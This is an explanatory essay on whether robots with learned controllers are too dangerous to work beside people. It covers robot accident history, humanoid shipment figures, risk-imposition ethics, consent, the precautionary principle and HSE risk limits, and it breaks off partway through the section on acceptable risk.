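# Whether robots that cannot be fully controlled are too dangerous to work beside people

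## Which robots are meant, and what about them cannot be controlled

A robot is a powered machine that moves tools, goods or itself under the control of a computer. For decades, most industrial robots have repeated a fixed set of motions behind a fence. Some newer ones use software trained on data to select their movements, and their makers want to put them next to people on assembly lines, in warehouses and shops, and eventually in homes. Nobody can list in advance everything such a robot will do. Whether that makes it too dangerous to work beside depends partly on what "cannot be controlled" means. People use the phrase for at least four properties, some of which older factory robots also have.

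### One task, two kinds of robot

Consider a robot that picks up a metal bracket and hands it to a worker, who bolts it to a frame.

If the robot is pre-programmed, an engineer has written out its motions in advance. The arm goes to a fixed point, closes its gripper, swings along a set path to a second point and opens the gripper when the worker presses a button. Before anyone switches the machine on, the engineer can say where each joint will be at each moment, how fast the bracket will travel and what volume of space the arm will sweep, but not where the worker's head will be. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, points out that such an arm may weigh more than an adult, and that it will complete its swing even if something is in the way unless its designers added safeguards. The usual remedy is a workcell, a barriered area where the robot works apart from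 people. The arm then no longer passes the bracket directly to the worker, but sets it on a turntable so the worker can take it from the other side.

A learned controller is software that chooses the robot's movements, and engineers train it on data instead of writing it as rules. One current type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "pass me the bracket" and produces a stream of joint movements. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that Galbot, a Chinese manufacturer, has developed models of this type for factory work. Such a robot is useful because it may be able to find a bracket that is lying upside down and bring it to the worker's hand wherever the hand is. The engineer still knows how far the arm reaches, the top speed of each joint and the greatest force the motors can produce, but nobody wrote the path the arm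 follows. If the worker puts on an unfamiliar glove, or a colleague reaches across the bench, the arm may or may not move as it did in testing.

A learned controller can be hard to predict even if it always gives the same output for the same input, because it hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Almost all of those pictures are meaningless speckle, but a factory camera could still plausibly record far too many others to test one by one. Engineers can run thousands of trial handovers and count the failures to get a failure rate for similar conditions, but they still won't know everything the arm will do in different ones.

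### Four meanings of "cannot be fully controlled"

The most familiar meaning, shown by the handover, is that nobody can list the controller's output in advance. The output of a pre-programmed arm can be listed as long as the arm works correctly. The arm can malfunction and move in ways nobody intended, but engineers can go through its parts and ask what happens when each one fails. They have no comparable list of parts for a trained network, because its behaviour depends on all its numerical settings together.

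Open-ended surroundings are a separate problem, which comes more from the place than from the software. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a difficult example from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit: a home with children, pets and clutter, where people move unpredictably, the light changes and objects lie half hidden. A fence works by keeping out anything the engineer did not put there. If the fence is removed or somebody climbs over it, a pre-programmed arm has this problem in full. It may even be worse off than a robot with a learned controller, which can at least steer around a hand that its camera detects.

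Some robots cannot be made safe just by switching them off. Engineers want a machine to have a safe state, a condition it can enter at any time in which it cannot hurt anyone. For an arm on a fixed base, that state is a standstill with the power cut. A two-legged humanoid is dynamically stable, so it needs power and constant correction to stay upright, and cutting the power in mid-step makes it fall. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study from Siemens, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual method of making a machine safe creates a hazard. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), an emergency stop for a humanoid has to run a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe position. A fall is dangerous because humanoids are heavy. In *A Pathway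 Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) give the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg, nearly always with a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. They warn that one could collapse onto a toddler or an elderly person. This problem comes from the legs rather than from learning, so a pre-programmed robot on two legs would also have it, while a fixed arm with a learned controller would not.

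In the remaining sense, a robot cannot be fully controlled because its users can instruct or alter it in ways its makers did not foresee. The Sheffield engineer Sandor Veres observed in *How can we ensure robots make the right decisions?* (2014) that an accident may turn out to have happened because the user taught the robot the wrong thing or asked it for something inappropriate. Pre-programmed robots have a milder form of this weakness, since a technician can load the wrong program or bypass a safety switch. But that takes access and some skill, and a second engineer can read the altered program before it runs. If a robot takes spoken requests, anyone within earshot may be able to change what it does next.

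A robot may have all four of these properties, as a humanoid in a shop might, or only some of them. For example, nobody can list all the outputs of an arm with a learned controller, but if the arm is bolted to a bench inside a workcell, there is little else to worry about while the gate stays shut.

### How close, and what counts as a risk

Who comes near the robot, and how close they get, matter as much as what drives it. The bracket, or its equivalent outside a factory, can reach a person in several ways.

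| Degree of closeness | How the object changes hands | Who is near |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The robot leaves it on a turntable or in a hatch and stays in its workcell | Trained staff, outside the barrier |
| Shared space at a distance | The robot sets it on a bench, and the worker steps up once the arm has stopped or withdrawn | Trained staff |
| Shared space with contact | It goes from gripper to hand | Trained staff |
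| Public place | The robot passes it to a customer or visitor | Anyone, including children, without training |
| Home | The robot fetches it for a resident | Residents and guests, infants and pets, with no supervisor |

A collaborative application is a task in which a person and a working robot share a space, whether or not they are meant to touch. The table reflects more than the distance between them. A robot in a shop may stand farther from customers than a factory arm stands from its operator, but the customers, unlike the operator, have had no training. Prather and Keller likewise divide the market into industrial, public and home settings and hold that each has its own safety requirements.

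In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a sharp edge on a bracket, or a casting still hot from the furnace. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A heavy arm behind a fence is therefore a serious hazard but a small risk while everyone stays outside. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh probability against severity. To compare a one-in-ten chance of a bruise with a one-in-a-million chance of death, somebody has to decide how many bruises are as bad as a death. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, and it is never zero when a working robot is within reach of people.

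A safety function is a part of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Ding and colleagues specify one for a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. In their trial, the robot carries a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of that space, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, guards the open side. When something breaks the beams or somebody presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a balanced standstill and stay still until an operator resets it.

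A stop like this does not depend on predicting the controller, because breaking the beam ends whatever movement the software had chosen. So a robot is not necessarily too dangerous just because nobody can list its movements. The engineer needs to limit what those movements can do to a person, which is a weaker requirement than listing them. The G1's stop is not fully separate from its controller, because the robot relies on its own balancing software to stand still, and Ding and colleagues could not give that software a reliability rating.

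### From the fence to the humanoid

The first known case of a robot killing a person involved no machine learning. Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where Litton Industries had built a five-storey automated store. One-ton vehicles with mechanical arms fetched parts from its racks. On 25 January 1979, Williams climbed to the third level, and the arm of one of the vehicles hit him from behind and killed him. (Judge Sullivan's 1987 appeal ruling gives the date as the 26th.) Posch writes that the inventory system had failed and that somebody asked Williams to collect parts by hand, but Sullivan says he was investigating a malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family said that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

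A jury awarded the family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. Justice Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, reports Litton's claim that Ford had promised to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system, which shuts the machine down, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss. Levin describes the machine as malfunctioning, so part of the cause was an ordinary fault. The other part was that a man was in the machine's work area with the power still on, and the machine moved whether or not anyone was there.

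Fences alone did not end such deaths. Posch recounts how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went over a safety fence in 1981 instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the power. He accidentally started the robot and it crushed him, while his colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In the United States in 1984, a 34-year-old man crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, three weeks after a one-week course in robotics. He apparently thought the back end of the robot was safe, but it crushed him.

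Another approach was to build a machine too weak to do much damage. After General Motors began looking for ways to make robots safe enough to team with people, J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the "cobot" in 1996. In the earliest versions, the worker supplied the force to move a load and the computer steered. Later ones added limited power, and light arms built to tolerate contact followed. Prather and Keller explain that such arms can work without a fence, provided they are designed to avoid touching people and their force is too low to be likely to hurt anyone they do touch. The word "cobot" can mislead buyers, though, because safety depends on the application. The same light arm is harmless when it sorts foam chips and dangerous when it holds a blade.

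Humanoid robots are heavy, as some earlier robots were. In October 2026, Koetsier expected them to leave their safety cages within 18 months. He named Agility Robotics (maker of the two-legged Digit), Boston Dynamics and 1X as companies with large advance orders for robots that work beside people. He also judged that the safety standards for robots without fences were far from ready.

### How many humanoids there are, and where

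Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a lower estimate of about 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. IDC counts more than 19,000 from China alone, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), and the percentage in that title implies a world total of about 24,400. A Chinese industry report gives a far higher count, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) in the Global Times. Some of the spread may come from differing definitions of a humanoid. Prather and Keller, for example, include machines on wheels, which need not fall over when the power goes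 off.

Counterpoint Research's series is the easiest to follow over time. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts that year's installations at 16,000, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's newest count, more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The two counts total about 54,000 robots in 21 months. It is unknown how many of them are working on a given day.

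Most of these humanoids are in China, where customers account for more than 85% of demand, by Smart Analytics Global's estimate. The American makers Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Most humanoids do not work beside people on a production line. In 2025, over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). The mix had begun to shift by the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint Research still attributes more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Based on Counterpoint's total, factories and warehouses accounted for roughly 4,000 humanoids in six months. All other uses, including homes, made up less than 3%. In the third quarter,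 growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places, DIGITIMES reports, where the people nearby have no training. So there is still little experience of humanoids working close to workers, and even less of humanoids in homes.

Veres described the underlying difficulty in 2014, before any of these machines were on sale. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture does little harm, and a toy robot is too weak to hurt a child. A factory arm that fits parts into cars is strong enough to kill, but it usually stands in a cage. A robot that helps a person assemble something works without a cage, and if it is strong enough to be useful, it may also be strong enough to injure that person without warning.

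## The moral case against exposing people to such robots

Putting someone in danger can be wrong even if nothing happens to them. A driver who speeds past a school does wrong whether or not a child steps into the road. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. An employer who stations a strong robot with a learned controller next to a packer imposes a risk on the packer. The case against doing so, put as strongly as possible, runs like this:

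1. People have a moral claim not to be put in danger for other people's gain.
2. Anyone who places a strong robot with a learned controller within reach of people puts them in danger, largely for other people's gain.
3. This is permissible only if those people freely agree to it, or if the deployer can show that the danger is small and that they get a fair return for bearing it.
4. Many of the people near such robots have not freely agreed.
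5. Nobody can show that the danger is small, because nobody can list what the controller will do or put a probability on its errors.

So it is wrong to place such robots within reach of people who have not freely agreed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The fifth is the weakest, because an engineer who cannot list a robot arm's movements may still be able to limit their force.

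The thinkers who supply the premises of this argument do not conclude that exposing people to such robots is wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) defends a right not to be put in danger, but also sets out when that right can be overridden. UNESCO's ethics commission, COMEST, calls learning robots "unpredictable", in contrast to "deterministic" ones, according to Genethique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, but it responded with an ethical framework for use in anything from engineers' codes of conduct to treaties. One branch of contractualism, a moral theory, comes closest to a ban, but even its supporters can accept a dangerous activity if the victims receive enough compensation.

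### The claim not to be put in danger

It isn't obvious why exposure would wrong a person who never gets hurt. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, object to two explanations, that a risk is itself a harm and that it impedes a person's autonomy. The autonomy explanation still fits robots quite well. A packer who has to plan every step around a moving arm has lost some freedom, even on a day when the arm touches nobody. Exposure may also cause psychological harm. Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023), in *Where Are We At?*, a review of the ethics of human-robot collaboration, list anxiety and burnout among the possible harms of working with collaborative robots. They also found that most ethical debate about future factories concerns job losses, and that the questions facing workers on the shop floor remain under-explored.

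A right not to be put at risk cannot be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' chance of being run over. Hansson points out that a strict right against any such increase would make human society impossible. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and the obvious remedy is to prohibit only risks above a threshold. Most people think it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion (figures from the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*).

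Hansson takes an objection to probability thresholds from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the traditional theory of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and a theory that sets no minimum size for harms has no principled way to set one for probabilities. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examined both thresholds and the alternative of letting people infringe the right as long as they compensate. Holm found serious practical problems with both, and concluded that paralysis, in which the right forbids almost every action, seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Regulators still set numerical limits, but they have to justify them on grounds outside the theory of rights.

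Hansson instead asks under what conditions one person may endanger another. Professional risk analysts usually answer that the total benefits must outweigh the total risks. Hansson rejects this answer, using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so the rule requires the manager to send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

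Hansson allows people to exchange risks, because a rule that each exposed person must gain more than they risk would be too strict. A pedestrian, for example, gets nothing from a stranger's driving. I may endanger you with my car if you may endanger me with yours, and the two risks need not be of the same kind. Someone may live beside a factory whose product they never use, and buy another product whose factory pollutes somebody else's air. The whole system of risks must work to each person's advantage.

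But even that rule permits too much. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class leads a protected life. This satisfies the rule because everyone gains. The final version adds that the system must be equitable, which gives each exposed person a right to a fair share of the advantages.

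A warehouse can be a small version of the two-class society. If the owner gets lower costs and the customers get faster delivery, while the packers get only the risk of collisions, the arrangement fails Hansson's test even if collisions are rare. It might pass if the robots took over the lifting that injures packers' backs, or if the packers received part of the savings.

Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and it doesn't specify how large the "system" is. The packers may lose if the system is only their warehouse, but they almost certainly gain if it is the whole economy, which also gives them cheap goods and medicines. On that broader reading, the criterion would hardly ever forbid anything. The narrow reading is more useful for judging a deployment, because an employer can change the terms in a warehouse but not in an economy.

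The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a British white paper, extends distributive justice to risk. It also mentions quarries in Australia where most of the machine operators were Aboriginal women, so autonomous machinery most affected an already disadvantaged group. The operators lost work rather than suffering injuries, and they received retraining. An assessor could likewise ask who bears the injuries robots cause and what those people get in return.

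### Each person's chance, or the injury someone will suffer

Contractualism gives a more exact account of what is fair to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, each on their own behalf, so small gains to many people don't add up. Sparing any number of people a headache cannot justify letting one person die. This seems to favour the case against robots, because faster delivery for a million customers could not outweigh one packer's death.

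But each packer has only a small chance of being killed, and contractualists disagree about how to count that chance. Ex ante contractualists consider what each person can expect before the robots start work, while ex post contractualists consider what somebody will probably have suffered afterwards.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view. Its main example, as recounted in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. Anyone who thought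 only of one child would therefore choose the second vaccine for that child. The doctors could tell every child, including those who will die, that they did what was in that child's best interest.

An ex post contractualist replies that at least one child is practically certain to die, and that this child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. The doctors should therefore use the vaccine that paralyses.

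Some deployments resemble the vaccine case. Suppose that lifting castings by hand will eventually ruin every foundry worker's back, and that a robot could prevent this at a tiny risk of death to each worker. The same people bear the risk and get the benefit, and Frick's argument for accepting the risk is strong here.

Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it. In one of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must choose where the villain shoots. A shot at the weak box will kill the person inside. Shots at the other 25 will disfigure the people in them, lowering the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, both kinds of contractualist will spare Zeta.

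If the boxes are instead opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. A shot at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 for shots at the others. The ex ante view now favours killing the person in the weak box, merely because nobody can see who it is.

A robot's camera may reliably miss one member of staff, perhaps a wheelchair user who sits lower than anyone in the training images. If the manager knows this, that person has an overwhelming complaint against being exposed to the robot. If nobody has checked, everyone seems to face the same small risk, and the complaint is weaker. The UK-RAS Network describes a comparable problem in self-driving vehicles, which may be more likely to miss members of some ethnic groups if their training images were biased.

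It would be perverse if a manager could make a deployment more acceptable by finding out less about it. Rüger reports a partial answer from Frick, that ignorance excuses the choice only if finding out more would cost more than anyone could justifiably be expected to spend. Trying the camera on every member of staff costs little, so a manager who skips it can't use ignorance as an excuse.

Frick's single-child argument does not apply when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who gain. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who live under flight paths but never fly. Ten million such people each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be injured. On the ex ante view, each has a tiny complaint, which the passengers' loss of air travel would easily outweigh. On the ex post view,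 somebody will suffer a severe injury, which counts for more than any passenger's loss, so air travel is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation. Customers who would be just as happy in a shop without a humanoid are in much the same position as the people under the flight path.

On the ex post view, a robot could be acceptable in a single workshop but wrong as a mass-market product, even though the risk to each person is the same. This is because Endörfer applies the view only to foreseeable harms, those that somebody in the exposed group will very probably suffer. If a robot gives each person near it a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury, the chance that anyone is injured in a workshop with five staff is about five in a million, so the harm is not foreseeable. If a fleet exposes ten million people, the chance is more than 99.99%. The difference makes some sense because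 different people make the two decisions. A manufacturer that sells to thousands of workshops should expect injuries that no single workshop expects, and should provide for them.

Endörfer's main point about that provision is that the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer a large payment after an injury to a tiny one in advance. With a one-in-a-million risk, a company that pays $500,000 to each person it injures offers everyone at risk the same expected value as one that pays them each 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents settled the matter. Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that people fear being left without compensation, or dislike risk more than the calculation assumes. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would address either concern and still leave the farmer with almost nothing.

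Compensation works only for losses that somebody can make good, and nobody can compensate a packer who has been killed. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a limit for such cases. Part of this limit is that it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but too great for anyone to realistically repair. An assessor who accepted this limit would prefer a robot that sometimes bruises people to one that hardly ever hits anyone but could kill.

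Contractualists have not settled the dispute. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as tenable, and Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. A deployer can try to satisfy both sides by keeping each person's risk small relative to their gain and guaranteeing proper compensation to anyone who is injured.

### Who can agree to the risk

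Much of the objection would disappear if the exposed people freely agreed to the risk. Hansson doubts that consent can be required as a general rule, because any resident could then veto every car in town, and people would block one another in "a society of stalemates". A workplace is small enough for an employer to ask everyone, but some answers count for less than others.

If a trained technician has read the trial records, knows that the robot sometimes closes its gripper too early, and could move to another bench on the same pay, their agreement to work beside it counts for a lot. It can count even if nobody knows the exact risk, just as volunteers can agree to take an untested drug if the doctors are honest about what they don't know. But the technician has agreed only to the robot as it was described, so if the manufacturer later installs a new version of the controller, the employer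 should ask again.

A packer on a temporary contract may get the same training and briefing, but would lose the job by refusing. Agreeing then shows only that the packer prefers working beside the robot to having no work. It doesn't show that the terms are fair, since the lower class in Hansson's imaginary society is also better off taking the dangerous jobs. Labour law helps only a little. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1981, protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger to life or health. Working beside a robot that nearly always works well is unlikely to count as such a danger until something has gone wrong.

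Visitors usually come for reasons unrelated to the robot. Shoppers who read a notice about it at the door can leave, but a courier who has to deliver there or a patient in a hospital corridor has less choice. None of them has had any training, and walking past a notice is weak evidence that they have agreed to a risk that even the shop's owner may not be able to estimate.

Children cannot consent. Parents can accept some risks for a child, but normally only when the child benefits. A home robot that mainly does housework exposes a toddler to danger mostly to give the parents free time. When another child visits, that child's parents may not even know that the robot is there.

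Children also cannot do much of what keeps a trained adult safe, such as staying outside a marked zone or stepping back when the robot's arm hesitates. The UK-RAS Network applies Kant's principle that "ought implies can" to machines that share control with people, so designers may give someone a task only if that person can do it. A deployer therefore cannot count on a toddler to keep clear, or on an adult to move away with a quarter of a second to react.

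The premise that many people near such robots have not freely agreed to the risk is therefore true, but more so in some places than in others. Consent can justify a good deal of risk in a well-run workshop but very little in a shop or a home with children, so there the deployer has to show that the risk is small and that the people exposed to it get a fair benefit in return.

### Acting without a probability

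The fifth premise is that nobody can show that the danger is small. Not knowing the exact probability of harm does not by itself set robots apart from other risks because, according to Hansson, people almost never know exact probabilities outside games with dice and coins. They simplify by treating what is very likely as certain, and how far they may do this depends on what is at stake.

Hansson gives the example of someone who is looking for mislaid ammunition, checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. If another person then points it at the searcher's head and asks to pull the trigger, the searcher can reasonably refuse. The evidence was good enough for putting the gun away but not for letting someone pull the trigger. Similarly, a thousand faultless handovers may be enough evidence to trust a robot that passes people sponges, but far too little to trust one that passes them knives.

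The precautionary principle turns this attitude into a rule. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, calls it a major policy principle in risk management. One of its stronger versions is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued in the United States in 1998. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", the statement calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than on the public. Read strictly, it would keep a robot away from people until the deployer had shown that it was safe.

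The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a strong principle forbids every option, including inaction. If a foundry keeps the robot out, its workers go on lifting castings by hand. That threatens their health too, and nobody can prove it safe. He argued that the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Defenders of the principle responded by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner restricted it to choices in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could suffer an unacceptable outcome if they reject that option. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel added a consistency requirement, under which the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not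 also count against it.

These answers make the precautionary principle defensible, but it no longer supports a general ban. Gardiner's conditions fit a heavy humanoid that serves snacks in a nursery, because nobody has reliable failure rates, the children can easily get their snacks another way, and crushing a toddler would be unacceptable. They do not fit a light, slow arm that hands plastic clips to a technician, since its worst blow would do little damage. Under Steel's requirement, the assessor must also examine the work that the robot would replace. If that work already injures people, anyone who argues for a ban on precautionary grounds has to explain why those injuries count for less.

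The fifth premise is also false wherever a deployer can show that the robot cannot seriously hurt anyone, or that it hardly ever fails in realistic trials. If the deployer can show neither, the premise is true of that deployment, and the deployer should keep the robot behind a barrier.

Hansson considers it irrational, and hard to defend morally, to ignore all early signs of danger that fall short of scientific proof. One unexplained swing of a robot's arm is a good enough reason to stop a trial, even before anyone knows how often it would happen again. Workers may also reasonably distrust a manufacturer's reported failure rate because, as Hansson notes, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for someone outside the field.

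### Colleagues and dogs are unpredictable too

We already live and work beside people and animals whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. A colleague may faint on the stairs or hit someone while turning round with a ladder, and a friendly dog may bite. Nobody thinks these risks justify keeping all colleagues and dogs behind fences, so unpredictability alone cannot make something too dangerous to be near.

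The comparison with human colleagues gives the defender of robots only limited support, partly because robots can be much stronger. A factory arm can easily crush someone by accident, which an unarmed colleague is unlikely to do. When people do control that much power, as forklift drivers do, employers train them and mark out lanes. A person who bumps into somebody also feels it and pulls back, while a robot pulls back only if it has working sensors to detect the contact.

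People also have a lifetime's practice in anticipating one another, and can often see when a colleague is tired. A robot with a learned controller may hand over hundreds of brackets perfectly and then fail because of an unusual reflection, without any warning sign that a worker could have noticed.

Robots that run the same software can also share errors. Suppose 100 robots each perform one handover, and each handover has a 1% chance of failing. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are among people, about one handover will fail, and the chance that all 100 fail is negligible. If the errors are completely shared, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once, perhaps because the company has just issued new gloves that the software can't handle. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a factory that can cope with one injury may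 be overwhelmed by 100 at once.

When robots share the same errors, a good safety record is weaker evidence of safety, because 100 robots that have met the same conditions may have tested only one situation. But an engineer who corrects a fault can often send the fix to the whole fleet, while each new human employee has to learn the lesson again.

It can also be harder to hold anyone accountable when a robot causes harm. A careless colleague can be made to explain, apologise or leave the job, and knowing this encourages people to be careful. A dog's owner can also be held to account, and in many countries must pay for a bite even without having been careless. After an accident involving a robot with a learned controller, the employer, the manufacturer and the supplier of the training data may all blame one another. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm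 and it seems unfair to blame anyone.

The comparison with dogs is the more helpful of the two for judging a deployment. People accept unpredictable dogs on conditions that depend on the dog and the place, such as a lead in the street or a muzzle on a dog that has bitten before. They can set sensible conditions because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years. Nobody has comparable experience of humanoids at close quarters, so for now the conditions for these robots should be stricter than may eventually prove necessary.

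### What people gain from having the robot close

Benefits matter because a fair return can justify a risk. But a benefit is a reason to let people work close to a robot only if the robot could not provide it from behind a barrier. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk.

Preventing injuries is a strong reason to use robots but a weaker reason to have people work beside them, because most of the benefit comes from moving people away from the work. Callari and colleagues report that the main purpose of installing industrial robots is to relieve people of repetitive, heavy and dangerous tasks. The UK-RAS Network says that autonomous farm machinery, such as combine harvesters, might put farm workers out of a job but could also greatly improve their safety in one of Britain's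 most dangerous occupations. Even in tasks that people and robots share, a robot that sets castings on a turntable spares a worker's back as much as one that hands them to the worker.

Working close to a robot is useful when a task needs the robot's strength and a person's fingers at the same time, for example when the robot holds up a heavy door while a worker fastens the hinges. It may also save floor space and a few seconds per part, though the employer gets most of that benefit. The UK-RAS Network recommends weighing the human errors that a machine would prevent against the limits of the machine and its training data. Design reviews are the natural place for this, but at least one contributor to the network's white paper has found that the reviews rarely leave time for it.

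Working close to a robot can also harm people in ways other than injury. Its sensors may record how fast each person works, and Callari and colleagues warn that it is still unclear how companies handle such data when passing it to management. A packer who lifts less but is constantly monitored may not be getting a fair exchange.

In care, the person at risk is often the person who benefits. Callari and colleagues cite studies in which assistive and companion robots reduced agitation and loneliness and improved social interaction, especially among vulnerable people such as patients with dementia. Some of these studies used robotic pets, whose benefits don't depend on strength, so the results are weak evidence about whether a machine strong enough to lift a patient would be worth its dangers. Such a machine would at least have a good reason to be close to people, because it couldn't help someone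 out of bed from a distance.

A shortage of workers is a good reason to put a robot near people only if those people suffer from the shortage. In a care home without enough night staff, a resident who falls may lie on the floor until morning, and would benefit greatly from a robot that could help. If a warehouse cannot find packers at the wage it offers, most of the benefit of a robot goes to the owner and the customers, while the remaining packers bear the risk. The care home therefore has the stronger moral claim to a robot that works near people, although its residents are less able than the packers to survive a mistake. Callari and colleagues expect collaborative work with robots to require more qualified staff, so robots could also create shortages.

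## How much risk is acceptable

Anyone who puts a robot near people who have not freely agreed to it has to show that the risk is small, which requires a limit to measure it against. An assessor can cap each person's yearly chance of death, compare the robot with a human worker, rule out certain kinds of harm, or require that the safety functions hardly ever fail. Neither capping each person's risk nor ruling out certain harms is enough alone, but the cap is the best place to start if somebody can estimate the risk. If nobody can, ruling out certain harms protects people better.

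*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts limits on risk into three kinds by the reasoning behind them. An equity-based limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, whatever the benefits of the activity. A utility-based limit compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology-based limit requires state-of-the-art safeguards everywhere. HSE finds that none of them works as a universal rule. Equity-based limits push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based limits put no upper bound on the risk to any one person. Technology-based limits would make a furniture factory install the clean-room equipment of a medicine factory. HSE therefore combines the three.

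### A ceiling on each person's risk

Under HSE's scheme, a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below a lower limit is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually ask for more precautions. Between the two, people may have to tolerate the risk in return for benefits such as jobs or cheaper goods, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million per year for both groups.

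A limit like this protects each packer no matter how much other people gain, but HSE's upper limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, is very lax. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, compared with 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. A robot that only just met the limit would expose the packer to about 13 times the yearly risk of death that farm workers faced.

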